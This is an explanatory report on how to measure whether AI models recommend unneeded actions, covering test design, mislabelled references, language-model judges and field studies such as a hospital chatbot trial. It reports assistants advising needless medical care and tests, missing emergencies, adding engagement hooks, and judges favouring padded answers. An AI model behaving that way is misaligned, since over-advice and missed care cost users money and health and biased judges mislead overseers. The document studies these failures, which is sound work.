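If the only action the assistant can recommend in the test is a visit, it can over-recommend only in cases that don't need one. A measured rate of 43% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 600 such cases, and about 22 points with 20.

How the tester selects cases also affects the rate. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models leave out medical advice that people need, and kept only scenarios that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models during pilot runs. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, and used only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. Difficult cases like these are good for comparing models, but they can't show how often ordinary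 users run into the problem.

Repeated runs show how much the advice varies, provided the tester scores each run separately. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each medical scenario three times and scored the majority answer. If an assistant recommended an unneeded visit in exactly one of every three runs, the majority answer would always be right, even though a third of users would get the bad advice.

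Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote the scenarios to change the patient's gender or tone. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on average after rewriting, while the accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 13 points. Someone has to check that the changes don't affect what care the patient needs. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues had a physician review 60 rewritten cases, and eight needed replacing because their content or urgency had changed.

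The answer format can matter even more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the same patient messages about four emergencies. The models recommended less than emergency care in 21% of answers when they had to reply with a single letter, and in 50% when they could answer freely. All of the free answers that recommended less than emergency care still told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. The models may have changed their advice between formats, or the scorers may have simplified it.

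Many of the free answers were also conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest letting the assistant ask questions and giving it scripted answers, as a trained actor would in person, before scoring its advice.

### Counting both errors

The *over-recommendation rate* is the fraction of possible unneeded actions that the assistant advised. The *under-recommendation rate* is the fraction of needed actions that it failed to advise. The *net count* is the number of unneeded actions it advised minus the number of needed actions it missed.

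Suppose that 400 of 1,000 cases need a visit to a doctor and 600 don't.

| Assistant | Needed visits advised (of 400) | Unneeded visits advised (of 600) | Over-recommendation rate | Under-recommendation rate | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 380 | 260 | 43.3% | 5% | +240 |
| Second | 200 | 200 | 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| Sends everyone | 400 | 600 | 100% | 0% | +600 |

The second assistant recommends exactly as many visits as people need, so its net count is zero. But it sends a third of the healthy people to a doctor and fails to send half of those who need one, which a clinic couldn't detect just by counting the patients who arrived.

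The net count also depends on the mix of cases. If only 100 of 1,000 users needed a visit, the first assistant, with the same error rates, would send about 390 people unnecessarily and miss 5. About 80% of the visits it recommended would be unneeded, compared with 41% in the test.

When an assistant can recommend many different actions, the over-recommendation rate depends on how many possible actions the tester lists. The driver needed two checks, and the assistant recommended three more. If the tester lists eight possible checks, six are unneeded and the rate is 50%. If she lists twenty, eighteen are unneeded and the rate for the same answer is 17%. Rates are therefore comparable only between assistants tested on the same list.

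Gloaguen and colleagues' results show why a test needs to count both unnecessary changes and missed repairs. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was already fixed, raised the share of repaired programs it left alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. But among programs with a faulty or incomplete repair, the same instruction raised the share it wrongly left alone from 77% to 94%. A test with only repaired programs would have measured the large improvement but not the increase in missed repairs.

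To combine the errors into one score, a tester has to decide how bad each kind is. If missing a needed visit is 10 times as bad as advising an unneeded one, the first assistant's errors total 460 and the errors from sending everyone total 600. If it is 30 times as bad, the totals are 860 and 600. Sending everyone scores better whenever missing a needed visit is more than 17 times as bad as advising an unneeded one.

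Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these numbers because similar weights rank the models in nearly the same order, but a stable ranking doesn't mean a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Publishing both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Even an assistant that makes no mistakes will seem to over-recommend if some labels are wrong. Suppose the experts mislabel 10% of the 1,000 cases at random, marking 40 of the 400 needed visits as unneeded and 60 of the 600 unneeded visits as needed. The test now has 580 cases labelled as needing no visit, and the assistant recommends a visit in 40 of them, an apparent over-recommendation rate of 6.9%. It also seems to miss 60 of the 420 visits labelled as needed, an apparent under-recommendation rate of 14.3%.

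Adding more do-nothing cases makes the measured over-recommendation rate more accurate but the under-recommendation rate less accurate. If 900 of the 1,000 cases needed no visit, the faultless assistant's apparent over-recommendation rate would drop to 1.2%, but its apparent under-recommendation rate would rise to 50%, because half of the cases labelled as needing a visit would be mislabelled healthy people.

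An error rate of 10% is plausible. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, individual physicians agreed with the majority of three physicians 90.5% of the time. Majority voting removes many random mistakes. If three experts each make independent errors in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in 2.8%, and the faultless assistant's apparent over-recommendation rate falls from 6.9% to about 1.9%.

But a majority vote also hides disagreement. If the 90.5% compares each physician with a majority that included his own vote, the physicians split two to one on more than a quarter of the decisions. Suppose two mechanics say the driver doesn't need her wheel bearing checked and a third says she does. The majority vote labels the check unneeded, so an assistant that recommends it is penalized as much as one that recommends the battery test, which all three mechanics reject. Testers can avoid this by publishing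 the votes and scoring the unanimous cases separately.

Voting doesn't remove a bias that the experts share. The Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves would probably label those funds as needed, however many of them voted. Shared bias can also make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose the experts wrongly approve 100 of the 260 unneeded visits that the first assistant recommends. The assistant's measured over-recommendation rate then falls from 43.3% to 32%, and its under-recommendation rate falls from 5% to 4%. Experts who earn nothing from the action are a safer choice, and a tester can check their labels with a few planted cases.

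### Language models as judges

Because reading thousands of answers takes a long time, many testers now use a language model to score them. Using the model to record what an answer recommends is much safer than using it to decide whether the user needed what was recommended.

Hua and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the patient's words, the assistant's answer and four possible labels, without saying which label was correct, and asked it only which action the answer advised. Two human reviewers checked 120 answers, and one agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% of them and the other on 85%. Wu and colleagues' automated scorer matched physicians about as closely as physicians matched each other.

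Experts have more trouble agreeing on what the patient needed than on what an answer advised. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 disputed answers. He agreed with at least one of the two language-model judges on what each answer advised. But the advice he considered appropriate fell within the reference standard in only six of the 15 cases.

A language model that judges what users need may also share the bias it is supposed to detect, because it probably learned from many of the same web pages as the assistant. Trying a different judge is a useful but partial check. Huang and colleagues found that their ranking of 26 models barely changed when they used judges from other companies. That supports the ranking, but all the judges could still be too lenient or too strict.

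All of those judges also applied the same definitions. Huang and colleagues count a reply as an "engagement hook" if it prolongs the conversation beyond what the user asked for, but a user may need more than she asks for. If the driver asks only which garage is cheapest, asking her when the noise occurs goes beyond her request, even though she needs to be asked.

Gringras found a similar problem with his scoring rules. A language-model judge found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the answers that a more structured evaluation had flagged. Two physicians using the judge's rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. He concludes that the rules made the judge miss omissions because they limited the penalty for a refusal that pointed the patient to other help. The structured evaluation was also run by a language model and may be wrong too, but the result shows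 that agreement with physicians doesn't prove a judge is accurate.

Simple agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. In the 1,000 cases above, a judge that always answered "no visit" would be right 60% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. This judge's kappa is (0.6 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that judges which agreed with people about 85% of the time on a common test had a kappa of only about 0.5. They also found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured an answer because of its position.

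A judge's preference for long answers would be especially harmful here, because extra recommendations make an answer longer. The recent evidence seems contradictory. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

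The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers, which vary in quality as well as length, while Soumik changed little except the padding. Newer models can't explain the difference, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21. Llama's correlation in the Norman test was only 0.001. Soumik's test is closer to the problem of needless advice, but it had only 50 pairs that tested padding, so the smaller scores may be due to chance. Soumik also found that all five judges preferred formatted text to plain prose, four of them strongly, which could favour an assistant that presents its five checks as a list.

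A tester can measure a judge's bias toward long answers by adding an unneeded battery test to a good answer about brakes and seeing whether the score goes up. The bias matters less if the judge only records which checks an answer recommends, because the tester then uses the reference standard to determine whether the driver needed them.

Even with good labels and judges, a tester can't tell from an over-recommendation rate of 43.3% why the assistant gives unneeded advice. The rate would be the same whether the operator earned a commission, users had rated long answers higher, or the assistant had copied overcautious web pages. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that their agents make needless edits because the agents are trained mostly on tasks that require a change. To test that, someone would have to train an agent on a different mix of tasks and give it the same 200 repaired programs.

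## How can it be measured when nobody knows what was needed?

Most people who ask an assistant about a noise or a pain have a problem that nobody has diagnosed yet, and no company can have a panel of experts review every conversation. Researchers can still look for excess without knowing what users needed, by comparing versions of the assistant, kinds of user, or what happens after different advice. Four of these comparisons are useful, but they rest on different assumptions and don't all measure the same thing.

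### Vary only the incentive

Suppose a researcher suspects that a commission on car checks affects an assistant's advice. She sends 400 drivers' messages to two versions of the assistant, which differ only in whether their instructions mention the commission. If the version with the commission recommends an average of 3.1 actions per message and the other 2.2, the commission caused the extra 0.9. Both versions answered the same messages, so the drivers' needs can't explain the difference.

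She can also run the test on real users by randomly assigning each driver a version. With enough drivers, the two groups will have similar needs on average, even though nobody knows what those needs are.

But the result doesn't show that 2.2 was the right number. If drivers needed 1.5 actions on average, both versions recommend too much. If they needed 3.1, the commission may have corrected a shortfall, as it can in Inderst and Ottaviani's model when an adviser would otherwise not bother to investigate. The averages also don't show which actions changed. The commission might add 1.4 checks that earn money and remove 0.5 free remedies, such as tightening a loose clip, so the researcher should compare the lists item by item.

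The comparison is valid only if nothing but the incentive differs. An instruction about commissions also mentions bookings, and that alone might prompt the assistant to suggest more of them. A third version, with instructions that mention bookings but state that the operator earns a flat fee, would help separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of mentioning bookings.

An incentive is harder to remove if it was introduced in training. If a company rewarded its model for drawing further messages, deleting an instruction won't undo what the model learned. To measure the reward's effect, the company would have to train one version with it and another without it, ideally several times each because results can vary by chance between runs. Few outsiders could afford this, but testing the effect of commissions isn't a substitute when the claim is about engagement.

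Lu's experiment in China used the same design on human advisers, telling doctors at random whether they would profit from the drugs they prescribed. Many other researchers have relied on changes in doctors' pay that they didn't control. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) describes two such studies of caesarean sections (C-sections) in the United States. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin found that the C-section rate rose by 0.7 percentage points for each $100 that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, added to the extra fee for the operation. But Gruber and Owings found that obstetricians also operated more when falling birth rates cut their incomes, with a 5% drop in income raising the C-section rate by 1 percentage point.

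So cutting an adviser's income can also increase the number of procedures, if he makes up the loss elsewhere. Johnson and Rehavi point out that these studies measure how doctors react to a change, not how much unnecessary care they were providing in total.

### Compare ordinary users with users who can judge

An adviser who exploits ignorance should treat experts differently from other people. Johnson and Rehavi tested this by studying doctors who gave birth. American obstetricians who charge for each service typically earn several hundred dollars more for a C-section than for a vaginal birth. A mother who is a doctor is better able to tell whether she needs the operation, and her obstetrician usually knows she is a doctor.

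In their model, an obstetrician can see how much each patient needs a C-section, and the operation is best for patients whose need is above a certain level. Uninformed patients follow her advice. Informed patients refuse a C-section they don't need, and bad advice annoys them more the further it is from the right answer. Suppose the annoyance is proportional to the error. If the obstetrician gains π from each C-section and thinks the patient is informed with probability p, she lowers the level at which she recommends one by (1 − p)π ÷ 2p. When π is 1, she lowers it by 1.5 if p is 1/4, by 0.5 if p is 1/2, and not at all if p is 1. If vaginal births pay better, π is negative and she recommends too few C-sections.

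The data cover first births in California from 1996 to 2005, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. In most hospitals, the C-section rate was about 2.1 percentage points lower for mothers who were doctors than for comparable mothers, whose rate was 29.1%. The whole difference came from C-sections that followed an attempt at labour, when a patient has little time to ask anyone else. The gap was still 1.7 points between mothers at the same hospital, so the doctors' choice of hospital explains only a small part of it.

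In Texas, where Johnson and Rehavi could identify many of the doctor-mothers' specialties, doctors whose training was relevant to childbirth had a rate about 4 points below that of other mothers. For doctors in other specialties, the gap was only about 1 point. If obstetricians were just being courteous to colleagues, the specialty shouldn't have mattered so much.

This gap alone doesn't show that money is the cause, so Johnson and Rehavi also compared hospitals with different financial incentives. About 15% of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer that paid nearly all its doctors a salary and saved money when a birth needed no surgery. Mothers who weren't doctors had a C-section rate almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both kinds of hospital.

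Johnson and Rehavi have better evidence that mothers who were doctors responded differently from other mothers than that they didn't respond at all. Their conclusion that the incentive barely affects patients who are doctors is a little too strong, because only 520 doctors gave birth in the insurer's hospitals. The p-value they report implies that the doctors' true rate there could have been almost 4 points lower than elsewhere or almost 5 points higher.

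The mothers' health helps show which group got the right amount of care. Outside the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers, and their babies less often needed a breathing tube. If the other mothers' extra operations had been necessary, the doctors who went without them should have done worse. Doctors may be better at preventing infections after the birth, but they can't do much to prevent a tear.

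In the insurer's hospitals, the C-section rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower for ordinary mothers than for mothers who were doctors. These ordinary mothers also had more tears and heavy bleeding than ordinary mothers elsewhere. They may have had too few C-sections, although some mothers would accept a higher risk of a tear to avoid surgery. Comparing ordinary patients with doctors can therefore reveal too little treatment as well as too much.

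These comparisons are valid only if the informed and uninformed clients had the same needs and preferences. Doctors may differ from other mothers in their attitude to risk, what their time is worth or how likely they seem to sue. Johnson and Rehavi argue that any of these might explain one of the findings but none explains the whole pattern. Their argument is fairly persuasive, but they can't rule out that doctors who chose the insurer's hospitals were unusual in some way that the records don't show.

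Chen and colleagues list other papers that report only limited effects of being well informed, including *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021), which also studied physicians as patients. One possible reason is that childbirth is an unusually good opportunity for a profitable recommendation, so other kinds of care have less excess for knowledge to prevent.

But a small gap can also mean that informed clients get the same bad advice as everyone else and follow it. For example, comparing the Canadian financial advisers with their clients would have suggested no excess, because both bought the same expensive funds. A large gap is therefore better evidence of excess than a small gap is of good advice.

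*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared estate agents selling their own homes with agents selling for clients. After controlling for differences recorded in the data, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent selling his own house keeps all of that, but an agent who keeps 1.5% of a client's sale price gets only about $170 of it for the extra work and waiting, so he has a reason to tell clients to accept an early offer.

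Unlike the comparison with doctors, this one removes the adviser's reason to mislead, because an estate agent selling his own house is also the client. An obstetrician treating another doctor still earns more from a C-section, and only the patient's knowledge has changed. The result depends on the houses and sellers being alike, but an agent's house might be more attractive in ways the data don't show, or the agent might be more patient than most sellers.

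An assistant is easier to test because a researcher can keep the problem the same. She writes two versions of the message about grinding brakes, one as the driver wrote it and one with an added sentence saying the writer is a mechanic, and sends each with and without the commission. Suppose the ordinary driver gets 3.1 recommendations with the commission and 2.2 without it, while the mechanic gets 2.0 and 1.9. The commission adds 0.9 recommendations for the driver but only 0.1 for the mechanic, so the assistant mostly recommends the extra checks to people who can't judge them.

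The gap of 0.3 that remains without the commission may reflect a real difference in need. A mechanic can check his own brake pads, so he has less need to be told to have someone else do it. The added sentence should change what the user can judge without changing what he needs, which is hard to do perfectly.

### Measure what the extra checks find

If users carry out the recommended checks, a researcher can count how many checks find a fault. The relevant figure is the *marginal yield*, the share of the additional recommendations, not of all recommendations, that prove useful. Suppose 1,000 drivers write to an assistant, a check costs a driver 5, and finding a fault is worth 100 to the driver.

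| | Checks | Faults found | Yield | Cost | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained version | 300 | 45 | 15% | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Eager version | 500 | 49 | 9.8% | 2,500 | 4,900 | 2,400 |
| Extra checks | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |

A check breaks even if it has a 5% chance of finding a fault, because 5% of 100 is 5. The 200 extra checks that only the eager version recommended found four faults, a yield of 2%, and left drivers worse off by 600. The eager version's average yield was still 9.8%, well above break-even, because it includes the 300 checks that the restrained version would also have recommended. Its operator could therefore truthfully say that its recommendations are worth following, even though the extra ones lost drivers money.

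The subtraction assumes that the eager version sends everyone the restrained version would send, plus 200 others. Suppose instead that it drops 50 of the original 300 drivers, ten of whom have faults, and adds 250 new ones, 14 of whom have faults. The totals are still 500 checks and 49 faults. But 5.6% of the added checks find a fault, which makes them worthwhile. The mistake is leaving out 50 drivers with a one-in-five chance of a fault.

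With an assistant, the researcher can test this assumption by having both versions answer every message. She then arranges a check for each driver if either version recommends one, and records which version did.

Having both versions answer the same drivers also removes much of the chance variation. If she gave each version its own random group of 1,000 drivers, one group might contain more faulty cars, and a difference of four faults would mean almost nothing. The extra checks could have found anywhere from no faults to about 23, a yield of over 11%. With the same drivers, the plausible range for the yield of the extra checks is about 0.5% to 5%, which is still wide but only just reaches the break-even point.

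*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) used marginal yield to study CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually a blood clot. The study analysed 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. Doctors ordered a scan on 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans found an embolism.

The 10% of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the 10% who scanned most scanned 8.2%. Doctors who scanned more generally found something in a smaller share of their scans, which suggests that they were scanning people at lower risk. If they had scanned more because their patients were sicker, that share should have been larger.

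Doctors see different patients, so Abaluck and colleagues couldn't compare doctors' results directly. They assumed that each doctor orders a scan when he thinks the patient's risk of an embolism is above his own threshold. If his threshold is 4%, he will find an embolism in about 4% of his borderline patients, the ones he nearly didn't scan. The researchers used medical records to estimate which patients were borderline for each doctor, then estimated his threshold from the share of those patients who had an embolism.

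For 84% of the doctors, scanning borderline patients cost more than it was worth. If these doctors had not scanned those patients, the number of scans would have halved and the net benefit of scanning would have risen by 60%. These figures depend on what Abaluck and colleagues assume about the cost of a scan, the benefit of treatment and the number of false alarms.

They found an even larger loss from scanning the wrong people. Doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer slightly less often than others, although scans of these patients were over 50% more likely to find an embolism. They also scanned Black patients less often despite their higher risk. If doctors had weighed the information in patients' records as well as possible, the net benefit would have risen by more than 300%, mainly because they would have found more emboli. The same doctors were therefore recommending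 too many scans for some patients and too few for others, and a campaign to reduce scans might have fixed only the smaller problem.

The emergency doctor who orders the scan isn't paid directly for it. He may worry about lawsuits or his hospital's finances, but the excess alone doesn't show that either concern caused it. Comparing marginal yield between versions can reveal the cause only if the incentive is the sole difference between them.

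The calculation also needs a value for each result. Abaluck and colleagues assume that a negative scan is worth nothing, arguing that it doesn't point to another treatment. For the driver, a clean result may have some value, because it narrows down where the noise comes from. If that is worth 2 to her, the break-even yield falls from 5% to about 3.1%. The extra checks in the example would still be excessive, but by less.

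Finding a fault can also be worth less than it seems. Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin argue in *When a test is too good* that CT scans detect emboli "that do not need to be found". According to *Has CT Scanning Caused Overdiagnosis of Pulmonary Emboli?*, a summary of their article, diagnoses rose a great deal while deaths from emboli across the whole population hardly fell. A smaller share of diagnosed patients died, which is what we'd expect if many of the additional emboli were harmless. If half the faults in the example were also harmless, finding a fault would be worth 50 on average, and the break-even yield would be 10%. Even the eager version's average yield of 9.8% would then be too low.

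Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied testing for blocked heart arteries across 246,265 emergency visits to one large American hospital. They trained a program on two-thirds of the data to predict which tests would find a blockage, using only what the hospital had recorded by the time the doctor decided whether to test. They used it to sort the remaining patients by risk.

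On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life it saved, which American health economists would usually accept. But there was still a large excess, since 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Finding patients whom doctors should have tested is harder, because nobody knows what those tests would have shown. The program might rate a patient as high-risk only because it lacks information the doctor had. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added patients' electrocardiograms, where available, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. So they looked at the 30 days after the visit and found that high-risk untested patients had serious heart problems at rates well above those at which existing guidelines would call for a test.

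If doctors judged risk correctly and gained something from each test, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model implies that they would test too many people but never too few. The study found both errors, which suggests that doctors misjudged the risk. For example, they gave too much weight to chest pain, which is what people expect a heart attack to feel like. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that encouraging doctors who test a lot to behave like those who test little can do harm, because doctors who test little also miss more of the high-risk patients.

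The same could be true of an assistant. A researcher who follows up only the checks it recommends can find unnecessary checks but not the ones it missed. She should also arrange checks for a random sample of the drivers it didn't send to a garage, or at least find out what later happened to their cars.

### Withhold a recommendation at random

A more direct way to find out whether a recommendation helps is to leave it out for some users. The assistant writes each driver a full answer, including an optional item such as a wheel alignment check. The researcher then removes that item for a randomly chosen group of drivers and compares the two groups' breakdowns, repair bills and lost time over the next year.

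Because the assistant would have given the recommendation to everyone in both groups, the two groups should have the same needs on average. The researcher also has to track later problems equally well in both. If drivers who went for the check are more likely to report faults, their cars will seem worse than the other drivers' cars.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used something close to this design, with the hospital's work schedule instead of a random draw. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and patients who arrived at the same hour on the same day of the week should be similar whoever is working. On average, patients did no better on shifts that tested more. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of about a third. An operator that looked only at the average result might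 have dropped a recommendation that was saving lives.

A trial has to be large to detect a change in how often rare problems occur. Suppose a breakdown costs a driver 500 and the check still costs 5, so it pays for itself if it prevents one breakdown per 100 drivers. If 5% of drivers would break down without the check and 4% with it, the researcher needs about 6,700 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

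But many drivers will ignore the recommendation. If only one in five follows it, the breakdown rate in the group that sees it falls only from 5% to 4.8%, and the trial needs about 183,000 drivers in each group. The hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. It randomised access to a whole chatbot rather than to single recommendations, and only 17% of the patients with access used it. Large operators have enough users for such a trial, but most outside researchers don't.

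A small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that the check was unnecessary. The researcher still has to rule out a benefit large enough to justify the cost of the check, which here is one breakdown prevented per 100 drivers who follow the advice.

Ethics limits this design more than statistics does. A trial should not withhold advice to check the brake pads from a driver whose brakes are grinding, however useful the result would be. The design is acceptable only for recommendations whose value competent people doubt, and where a mistake would be easy to correct. Drivers should agree to take part, and someone independent of the operator should be able to stop the trial if the group without the recommendation does worse. These limits mean the trial can't test advice about rare but serious dangers, where over-caution may be most common.

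A milder version of the trial leaves the item in the answer but randomly moves it from the main list to a section on optional checks. Nobody loses the information, but the effect will be smaller, so the trial will need even more users.

### Satisfaction, acceptance and return visits

Operators already have figures such as ratings, the share of suggestions that users accept, and how many users come back, but none of these can replace a measure of need.

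Of the 200 drivers who went for extra checks in the example, 196 learned that nothing was wrong. Many of them will be relieved and grateful, and the four with faults will be even more grateful. The eager version could therefore get better ratings because of checks that left drivers worse off as a group. Satisfaction can also fall for reasons that have little to do with excess. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits, perhaps because it had changed what they expected from the doctor.

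How often people accept recommendations mostly measures how much they trust the adviser. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, uninformed patients accept every C-section their obstetrician recommends, so their acceptance rate is 100% whether she recommends too many or too few. Acceptance by people who can judge the recommendation themselves is more informative. If mechanics who asked about their own cars regularly declined the battery test while other drivers booked it, that would be a good reason to examine the test more closely.

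Return visits are just as ambiguous. Some drivers come back because the advice failed. Chen and colleagues found that patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but they caution that the difference may reflect how people seek care rather than better health.

### What each design can prove

A researcher can combine designs to show both that a commission caused extra checks and that those checks were excessive. She would vary only the commission, then measure the marginal yield of the checks it adds.

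| Design | Can it prove excess? | Can it prove the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Vary only the incentive | No, because the lower number may also be wrong | Yes, for the incentive that varied |
| Compare ordinary users with informed ones | Partly, if both groups have the same needs and the informed ones judge well | Only if the incentive varies too |
| Measure marginal yield | Yes, if one group of checks contains the other and the value of a result is known | No |
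| Withhold a recommendation at random | Yes, for that recommendation and those users | No |
| Vary only the incentive and measure the marginal yield | Yes, on the same conditions as for marginal yield | Yes |

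## Do assistants recommend too much in ordinary use?

Assistants often recommend more medical care than people need, even when nobody has told them to favour a product or a provider. They also fail to recommend care that people need, sometimes in the same test. There is much less evidence outside medicine, and not all of it suggests that assistants recommend too much.

### Assistants compared with doctors

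Gourabathina and colleagues had physicians and five language models answer three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The gap often grew when the researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message.

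The models made different mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patients' descriptions became more emotional and colloquial. DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended unneeded visits and tests, and it also often missed needed ones.

The comparison probably favors the physicians a little, because the majority vote they were scored against seems to have included their own votes. Only about a quarter of the cases that physicians judged came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. The others included exam-style skin cases and GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other four are fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025.

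Newer products still make both errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, on cases written by clinicians. According to Hua and colleagues, the service recommended too much care in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases that people could manage at home, and too little in 51.6% of the clear emergencies.

ChatGPT Health recommends too much care in some home-care cases and too little in some emergencies. Caution alone can't explain both errors, because a cautious assistant would send more people to emergency care, including those who need it. ChatGPT Health seems to favor the middle level of care, such as seeing a doctor within a few days. An assistant that gave everyone that advice would recommend too much in every home-care case and too little in every emergency.

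Suppose 1,000 people used an assistant with these error rates, and 950 of them could stay at home while 50 had an emergency. It would recommend too much care to about 616 people and too little to about 26, but the 26 errors could easily matter more.

Real users may fare better or worse, since clinicians' cases are not a random sample of what people ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' comparison of answer formats showed that results also depend on how a tester collects the answers.

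### Advice before questions

In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. These people's first message may leave out most of what a doctor would want to know.

Hua and colleagues tested whether 11 models would ask for missing information before recommending care, both with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When asking for more information was the right step, the models given the instruction did so in only 33.5% of their answers.

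The instruction may partly explain that figure, since the phrase "action-oriented" does little to encourage questions. The scoring program also had to assign a single action to each answer, so if an answer recommended a doctor and then asked a question, the program might record it as a recommendation. But the models did poorly without the instruction too. On a scale where 100 means choosing the right action every time, they scored between 31 and 50 without it and between 47 and 63 with it.

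One exchange shows why these answers are hard to classify. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It recommended sitting or lying down, drinking water and eating something light. It then recommended emergency care if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of a dozen other signs, from chest pain to a recent head injury. After a paragraph on common causes, it ended by asking whether the user had eaten, had chest tightness or could walk steadily.

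Anyone who took the second part literally would call an ambulance the first time they felt dizzy. A phone nurse would probably have asked the questions first and dropped most of the list after a reply or two. Some of the warnings still belonged in the answer, because a user with a serious problem might not write back. But the answer covered too much at once, and a dizzy person had to read to the end to find the step they needed most.

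### A chatbot in a Chinese hospital

Written cases can't show whether people act on the advice. Chen and colleagues studied this with real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China, in June and early July 2025. Patients there book specialists directly, without a family doctor to guide them, and consultations average about nine minutes. About 44% of the patients were farmers.

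Chen and colleagues randomly chose 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors. When a patient booked one of these doctors online, typically about a day before the visit, a second random draw decided whether the patient got a link to a medical chatbot. The researchers could therefore compare patients with and without the link who saw the same doctor. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got the link. The researchers compared them with the chosen doctors' patients without the link to check whether the chosen doctors had changed how they treated all their patients, and found no sign of that.

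Patients had a link to the chatbot for 5,828 visits and used it before 17% of them. Across all these visits, including those where the patient didn't use the chatbot, having the link led to about 27 more visits with a test and 46 fewer with a prescription per 1,000 visits.

If the link affected only patients who used it, the effect on them was about six times as large. Among users, about 16 more visits per 100 included a test and 27 fewer included a prescription. These users were younger than average and more often male and employed, so the figures might not apply to everyone.

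The total cost of care didn't change measurably. Three to six months later, visits by patients who had been given the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, while the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The evidence for a lasting effect on tests is weak, but such an effect could mean that one conversation changed what some patients asked for later.

Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether these patients got too many tests. They measured whether doctors ordered tests, but not whether the tests found anything, so we don't know how often the additional tests found a problem. Some patients probably benefited from fewer prescriptions, since overprescribing is common in China, but others may have gone without a drug they needed.

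A doctor also had to agree to each test. Among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful, access raised testing by about 9 points. Among the others, the increase was less than 1 point and could easily have been chance. Chen and colleagues think the receptive doctors were granting patients' requests, but can't rule out that some ordered tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients.

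### Was the chatbot avoiding liability?

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's advice to guardrails that protect developers from lawsuits. Engagement is an unlikely explanation, because the link stopped working after the visit and more than 80% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. However, the startup had built the chatbot on a general-purpose model, which might have learned habits from users elsewhere.

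In the logs, the chatbot recommended tests much more readily than medicines. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies. When it mentioned tests, it nearly always recommended them without any caution, but it did the same for only 7.8% of its mentions of antibiotics and 3.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine.

Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they mentioned tests, each model recommended them without caution 92% to 99% of the time, so the behavior isn't limited to one chatbot or to older models.

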